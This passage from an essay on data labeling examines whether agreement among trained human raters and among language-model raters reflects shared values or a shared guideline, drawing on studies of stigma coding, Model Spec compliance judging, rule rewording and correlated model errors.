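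Training therefore seems to have reversed few judgments, but the comparison provides little evidence about values. The prompts included mathematics, logic and tables, where people can agree simply because one answer is right. The groups differed in education as well as training, and without figures for agreement within each group, the 70% has no baseline.

### A newcomer joins an experienced team

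*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) included something like a newcomer test, though it wasn't designed as one. Raters used a codebook of definitions, decision rules and examples to judge whether news articles and Reddit posts expressed stigma about conditions such as schizophrenia. In the second round, three experienced raters labeled 120 texts, and the AC1 for each pair of raters was between 0.51 and 0.81.

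In the third round, a doctoral student in psychology replaced one of the professors. On 150 texts, the student's AC1 was 0.08 with one returning rater and 0.11 with the other. The returning raters' AC1 with each other was 0.49, only slightly below their 0.52 in the previous round.

The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the returning raters found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. A reader can use these percentages and the agreement rates to work out who disagreed in which direction.

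| Number of texts | First returning rater | Second returning rater |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer marked stigma, returning rater did not | 62 | 65 |
| Returning rater marked stigma, newcomer did not | 7 | 2 |

The newcomer marked nearly all the texts that the others had marked, plus more than 60 others. This suggests a consistent but much lower threshold for stigma, like that of a strict reader on a lenient team in the fasting example. A careless labeler would have missed many of the texts that the others marked.

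The source of the threshold is less clear. In the same round, the project introduced a new decision rule that asked raters to separate texts that display stigma from texts that only discuss it. The returning raters used the same rule on the same texts and their agreement did not fall, so neither the rule nor the texts can be the whole explanation. But the rule may have been easier to apply for people who had discussed the earlier disputes. The newcomer, who studies stigma, may also have believed that more kinds of language are harmful, or may have had an unusual standard. Testing several newcomers would show whether the codebook regularly leads readers to a lower threshold, and asking each of them both questions would help separate their reading of the codebook from their own views.

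Baes and colleagues followed the usual practice of discussing the disagreements and revising the guidelines, and they gave raters a training exercise before the next round. This is a sensible way to produce consistent labels. But if the newcomer later agreed with the team, that alone would not show that the newcomer had changed their mind.

### Two inferences that don't follow

Agreement within the two invented teams doesn't show that their members share values, and Röttger's experiment shows that this problem also occurs in practice. Agreement is much better evidence of shared values if it existed before training, or if it survives training in opposite directions. The two invented teams still agreed on the 80 items outside the fasting clause, and they may well all think it wrong to urge a teenager to starve. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey of eight countries in which views on sexually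 explicit language varied widely but people everywhere considered support for mass murder very harmful. If trained raters agree about support for mass murder, the guideline is probably not the only reason.

Trained raters may also share values, so the opposite inference, that they share only a rulebook, is no safer. Training may teach people a rule they already believed in, or it may settle only where to draw the line between labels. For example, a strict and a lenient rater can care equally about people with eating disorders but disagree about the factual question of whether a number of days harms them. Training them on one reading would then add a rule to a value they already shared.

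Training can also change raters' minds. A rater who learns that some patients treat fasting figures as goals may come to sincerely support the strict reading. People acquire many of their views at work, so a view learned from an employer can still be the rater's own. Whether the rater still holds it some months after the contract ends is a better check than where they learned it.

The same training does not always lead raters to agree, either. In the final labeling by Pastor and Oostdijk, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches with the same task and guidelines. They found that the difference depended mainly on which raters worked on a batch, not on its content, and concluded that some pairs converge more naturally than others.

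The raters in *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in persuasive comments, used one codebook and discussed examples in a brief training session. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.40, and they fell into two clusters and differed in how readily they called a comment a story. *ARGUS* interprets this as a stable difference in perspective. Clustering can find groups even in random labels, so the evidence would be stronger if the same clusters reappeared on a new batch of comments. Neither study is about moral values, but both suggest that raters differ in ways that training doesn't remove.

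### When "human preferences" is the wrong name

A developer could reply that none of this matters for prescriptive labels, since they record how a rule applies, not what the rater thinks of it. A rater who finds the fasting rule overcautious but applies it correctly is doing the job well. For prescriptive labeling, a kappa of 1 within the strict team is a success, whatever its members believe.

This reply is right but incomplete, and shared values can even be a drawback. If the company later switches to the lenient reading, raters who believe in the strict one may find it harder to let fasting figures pass than raters who were only complying.

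Developers can mislead outsiders by describing such labels as "human preferences", the usual term for the comparisons that train a reward model. Suppose the two invented teams also compare responses with and without the figure. The strict team always chooses the response without it, and the lenient team always chooses the other. The two sets of "human preferences" contradict each other even though the raters came from the same pool and held the same opinions, and an outsider can't learn from the term which ruling each team followed.

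It also hides who made the decision. People can challenge a decision written in the guideline, but someone who is told that people simply preferred the cautious response has no reason to ask why the policy lead made that decision.

The name is accurate when raters reported their own preferences and the developer says who they were. Anthropic's raters in 2022 came fairly close to this when they picked the more helpful response largely by intuition. In many projects, raters follow the guideline on safety and their own taste on length or tone. These projects could record which comparisons depended on a guideline clause and call those policy labels.

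To gauge public support for its Model Spec, OpenAI compared people's rankings of responses with those of a language model told to apply the spec, and found that they agreed about 80% of the time on average. This is evidence about the spec, not about trained raters. OpenAI cautions that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the spec. It also notes that some statements in the spec can be read in many ways, such as the one about fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". Part of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people, not from the spec.

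As with agreement between raters, the average can hide disagreement over a single clause. If fasting questions made up 1% of the comparisons, the public could reject the company's reading every time and lower the average by at most one percentage point.

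## When the raters are language models

Many projects now use language models as raters for some or all of the labeling. The model receives a prompt containing the guideline, the item to label and the required answer format. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used a simple prompt of this kind, with all of OpenAI's Model Spec, a user's request and one response. The model had to explain which parts of the spec were relevant and then answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". Other projects replace the guideline with a rubric, a list of criteria that the model checks one by one, and some add labeled examples.

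A prompt for the fasting clause could contain only the sentence forbidding responses that "encourage dangerous dieting", the response with the figure, and a request for a verdict. The model then has to choose between the strict and lenient readings, as a person would, and nothing in the prompt favours either.

### Tuning the prompt on gold items

When the rater is a model, a project can use gold items to tune the prompt, for instance by including them as examples. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did this with 20 of its 30 labeled samples and tested the result on the other ten. The model's agreement score with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but with ten samples the gain could be chance.

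A project can also let a program rewrite the rubric until the model's scores match people's. *SPLICE* (2026) used this method to search for a rubric that would reproduce the human ratings in HelpSteer2. The search added rules that it inferred from the ratings, such as "default high" and an instruction that low scores on two of the qualities must not reduce the overall score.

Tuning the prompt therefore teaches the model whatever reading was used to assign the gold labels. In the earlier 20-item test, the five fasting items have the strict label, so a prompt that leads the model to the lenient reading can score at most 15, and the project keeps a prompt that leads to the strict reading. High agreement with the gold labels afterwards shows that the model applies the same reading, but it isn't evidence that the clause supports that reading.

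Many projects also run several models and take a majority vote. How well the result matches human raters depends a good deal on the question. In *PRBench* (2025), where raters decided whether a response met each criterion of a detailed rubric, two models agreed with experts at a kappa of about 0.60, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.59. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), raters chose the better of two outputs overall, and a vote of three models reached a kappa of only 0.30 with the majority of three experts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found a similar difference using the same five models on every rubric. The models' agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other on a rubric with checkable answers, but 58% and 66% as high on two subjective rubrics.

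### Three models apply one specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested how models apply a long guideline to hard cases. They generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as following the user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Five OpenAI models, including o3, answered the requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 itself then rated 5,000 of the responses for compliance with the Model Spec.

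Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, and pairs of raters agreed on between 68% and 77% of responses. Claude was the strictest overall, flagging 48.1% of responses as problematic (non-compliant or ambiguous), compared with 36.5% for Gemini and 35.5% for o3. The published rates imply that Claude raised a flag and o3 did not on about 23% of all responses, while the reverse happened on about 10%, so adjusting overall strictness could not eliminate their disagreement.

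In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The response gave a detailed outline without the two topics. o3 judged it compliant because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude judged it non-compliant because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. Both relied on the spec's requirement for accurate information, which doesn't settle whether an omission can make a response inaccurate. The fasting clause has a similar gap, since it leaves open whether stating a bare fact can count as encouragement.

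The researchers report that most disagreements they examined came from different interpretations rather than oversight. They recommend using such cases to find clauses that need a definition or another example. This seems sound, but the kappa of 0.42 applies to requests written to be difficult, and ordinary requests would probably produce more agreement.

The voting rule mattered even more than the choice of rater. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five responses failed the check 9.7% of the time by majority vote, and 49.4% of the time when one objecting rater was enough to fail a response.

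### Sixty responses and three people

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow their developers' published rules, again using models as raters. To check those raters, they hired three people through Prolific. Each person labeled the same 60 responses as complying or not complying with one statement from OpenAI's Model Spec. Kappa for the three pairs of people was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. The table compares each person's average agreement with the other two people and with three model raters.

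| Person | Average kappa with the other people | Average kappa with the models |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low kappa values to most responses being compliant, and a rare label does lower kappa. They therefore compare the values relative to one another and conclude that people agreed with the models at least as well as with each other.

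The explanation is plausible, but a kappa near zero still means that the raters could hardly agree on which responses were the rare violations. The comparison also depends on the third person, who agreed with almost nobody. Without that person, the two remaining people agree with each other at 0.23 and with the models at 0.21 on average, so the models' advantage disappears. With only 60 responses, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The study gives no good reason to think the models are worse than these three people, but matching them is a low standard because they barely agreed with each other.

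### The same rule in four forms

Rewording a rule can also change a model's verdict, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations, each in four forms, in both Korean and English. The affirmative and negated forms were equivalent to each other, as were the conditional form ("if the client has not asked for advice, ...") and the form with an exception ("this does not apply if the client has asked for advice"). Six low-cost models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, applied the criteria to 60 translated conversations and 144 short constructed cases.

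The researchers fixed their hypotheses, tests and model settings in a public repository 12 minutes before sending the first request. This is a form of preregistration, though without an independent registry. They expected four results and found two.

- Models from different providers agreed less with Korean rules (a kappa of 0.687) than with English ones (0.745), as predicted.
- The odds of disagreement were 5.6 times as high for the negated, conditional and exception forms as for the affirmative form, also as predicted.
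- Models from the same provider did not agree detectably more than models from different providers. The averages were 0.697 and 0.687 with Korean rules and 0.745 for both with English rules.
- Adding a satisfying and a violating example to each rule did not narrow the gap between the languages.

The constructed cases show the effect of form most clearly. The values are average kappas between models from different providers.

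| Form of the rule | Korean | English |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negated | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Conditional | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| With an exception | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Individual models also contradicted themselves, giving different verdicts on two forms with the same meaning 11–15% of the time across all cases. On the constructed cases with Korean rules, the rate ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. In one case, the rule was that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized, then marked the rule as violated.

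At least one verdict in each of these reversals must be wrong, because the two forms leave nothing to interpret differently. When Han and Kim sent the same request three times, five of the six models had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 or more with themselves, so many wrong verdicts would recur on a second try, unlike a person's slips. Repeating an item after a delay separates people's slips from their interpretations fairly well, but a project using a model should also rephrase the rule, or it may mistake a stable error for a considered interpretation.

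The study has no human labels, so it measures consistency and can't show which verdicts were right. Claude drafted all the materials, and two of the six raters were Claude models, but excluding those two raters widened the gap between the languages from 0.058 to 0.085. Stronger models may do better. Claude Opus 5.5, run only for reference, reversed its verdict between the affirmative and negated Korean forms in 3.5% of constructed cases.

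### What agreement among models can show

Suppose three models all mark the fasting response as a violation. They may agree because the clause is clear, or because they learned from much of the same text. If that text usually surrounds fasting figures with warnings, the models could all favour caution regardless of the clause, and they would then agree even if the guideline were vague or missing.

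A project can test whether a guideline clause affects a model's verdicts by removing the clause and asking only whether the response is acceptable. If the verdicts stay the same, the clause had little effect on them. The project can run this test on a model at any time, but it has to ask human raters for their views before training, so it can do so only once.

The evidence that models make the same mistakes is strong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared ten model raters with trusted labels and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent raters:

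n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation. Even when all ten raters agree, their votes carry only about as much statistical information as those of 3.5 independent raters.

Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each chose the right response in more than 90% of pairs on one test, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset, the vote was right 68% of the time, while the average member of the panel was right 71% of the time.

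Why the errors coincide is much less certain. Hossain and colleagues mention shared training data and similar later training, but say that their experiment does not identify the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also lists overly literal reading and conventions that the rubric leaves unstated, and cannot separate these from shared training. Each is compatible with high agreement under an unclear guideline. (Models don't always agree, of course, as the five that Oesterling and colleagues used as raters showed.)

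*SpecEval* describes a case in which all three model raters agreed on a doubtful verdict, a problem that a perfect agreement score would hide. A user whose friend lay unconscious beside a pool asked for the steps of CPR while an ambulance was on its way. Under the relevant Model Spec statement, the assistant was supposed to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give a disclaimer and only generic advice. Three models explained how to perform CPR, and all three raters marked each response non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the raters followed the statement's narrow wording against its spirit.

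*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The official regulation doesn't say how to grade an answer that reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. On three such answers, one examiner gave 1 or 2 points out of 10 and the other two gave between 6 and 8. The models converged on a lenient reading.

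None of the models consistently scored the answers as the strict examiner did. Twenty-two averaged 5 or more on the three contested answers, three fell in between, and one averaged 2.3 but gave one of the answers 5.5. Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 among three leading models and 0.36 among the examiners. Without the three contested answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73, so nearly all of the models' apparent advantage came from not reflecting one side of a real dispute. Three answers to one question are a small basis for a general claim about models. But a project that picked its model by agreement with these examiners as a group would tend to pick one that matched the lenient reading, since two of the three examiners held it.

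Clarifying a rubric can also make models agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. In a second study, Han and Kim (2026, *Agreement Without Alignment*) had a model rewrite the clauses on which five model raters disagreed most. On a dataset of news summaries, alpha among the raters rose by 0.069, while rewriting an equal number of other clauses had almost no effect on it. The raters' agreement with experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, the rewriting produced no clear gain in either kind of agreement. The rewriting model had no access to human labels, so it could make each clause definite but had no evidence of which definite version people would have chosen.

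### Running both readings

Model raters still have advantages over people, including low cost and speed. Han and Kim paid about $237 for 129,770 requests, roughly a fifth of a cent each, and collected them within a day. A project can therefore repeat every verdict several times to measure a model's consistency directly, which few projects could afford to do with people.

A project can also publish the entire prompt, which contains all the instructions the model received for the task. Human raters, by contrast, learn part of the standard from feedback and meetings that are never fully recorded. Outsiders can check whether the prompt contains the strict sentence or the lenient one, but they can't inspect what the model learned in training. They can use the prompt to reproduce the labels only while the same version of the model remains available, so the project should record the version and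 keep the original verdicts.

The greatest advantage is that a project can test alternative readings of a guideline before choosing one, without training a separate team of people on each. Suppose the 500 responses that state how long a person can fast are mixed in with thousands of others. The project can have the model label the whole set twice, once with "Stating how long a person can fast counts as encouragement, even without urging" and once with "Only urging counts as encouragement". The items whose labels change probably depend on the clause, including those on which human raters happened to agree. The policy lead can then see how each ruling would affect the labels, though a person should check a sample of the changes because some will be errors.

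However, someone first has to think of both sentences. In the Thai study, a project that relied only on the models would have had little evidence that the strict reading existed. It makes sense to have several people label a sample independently, before any discussion, and then write a prompt for each reading they defend.
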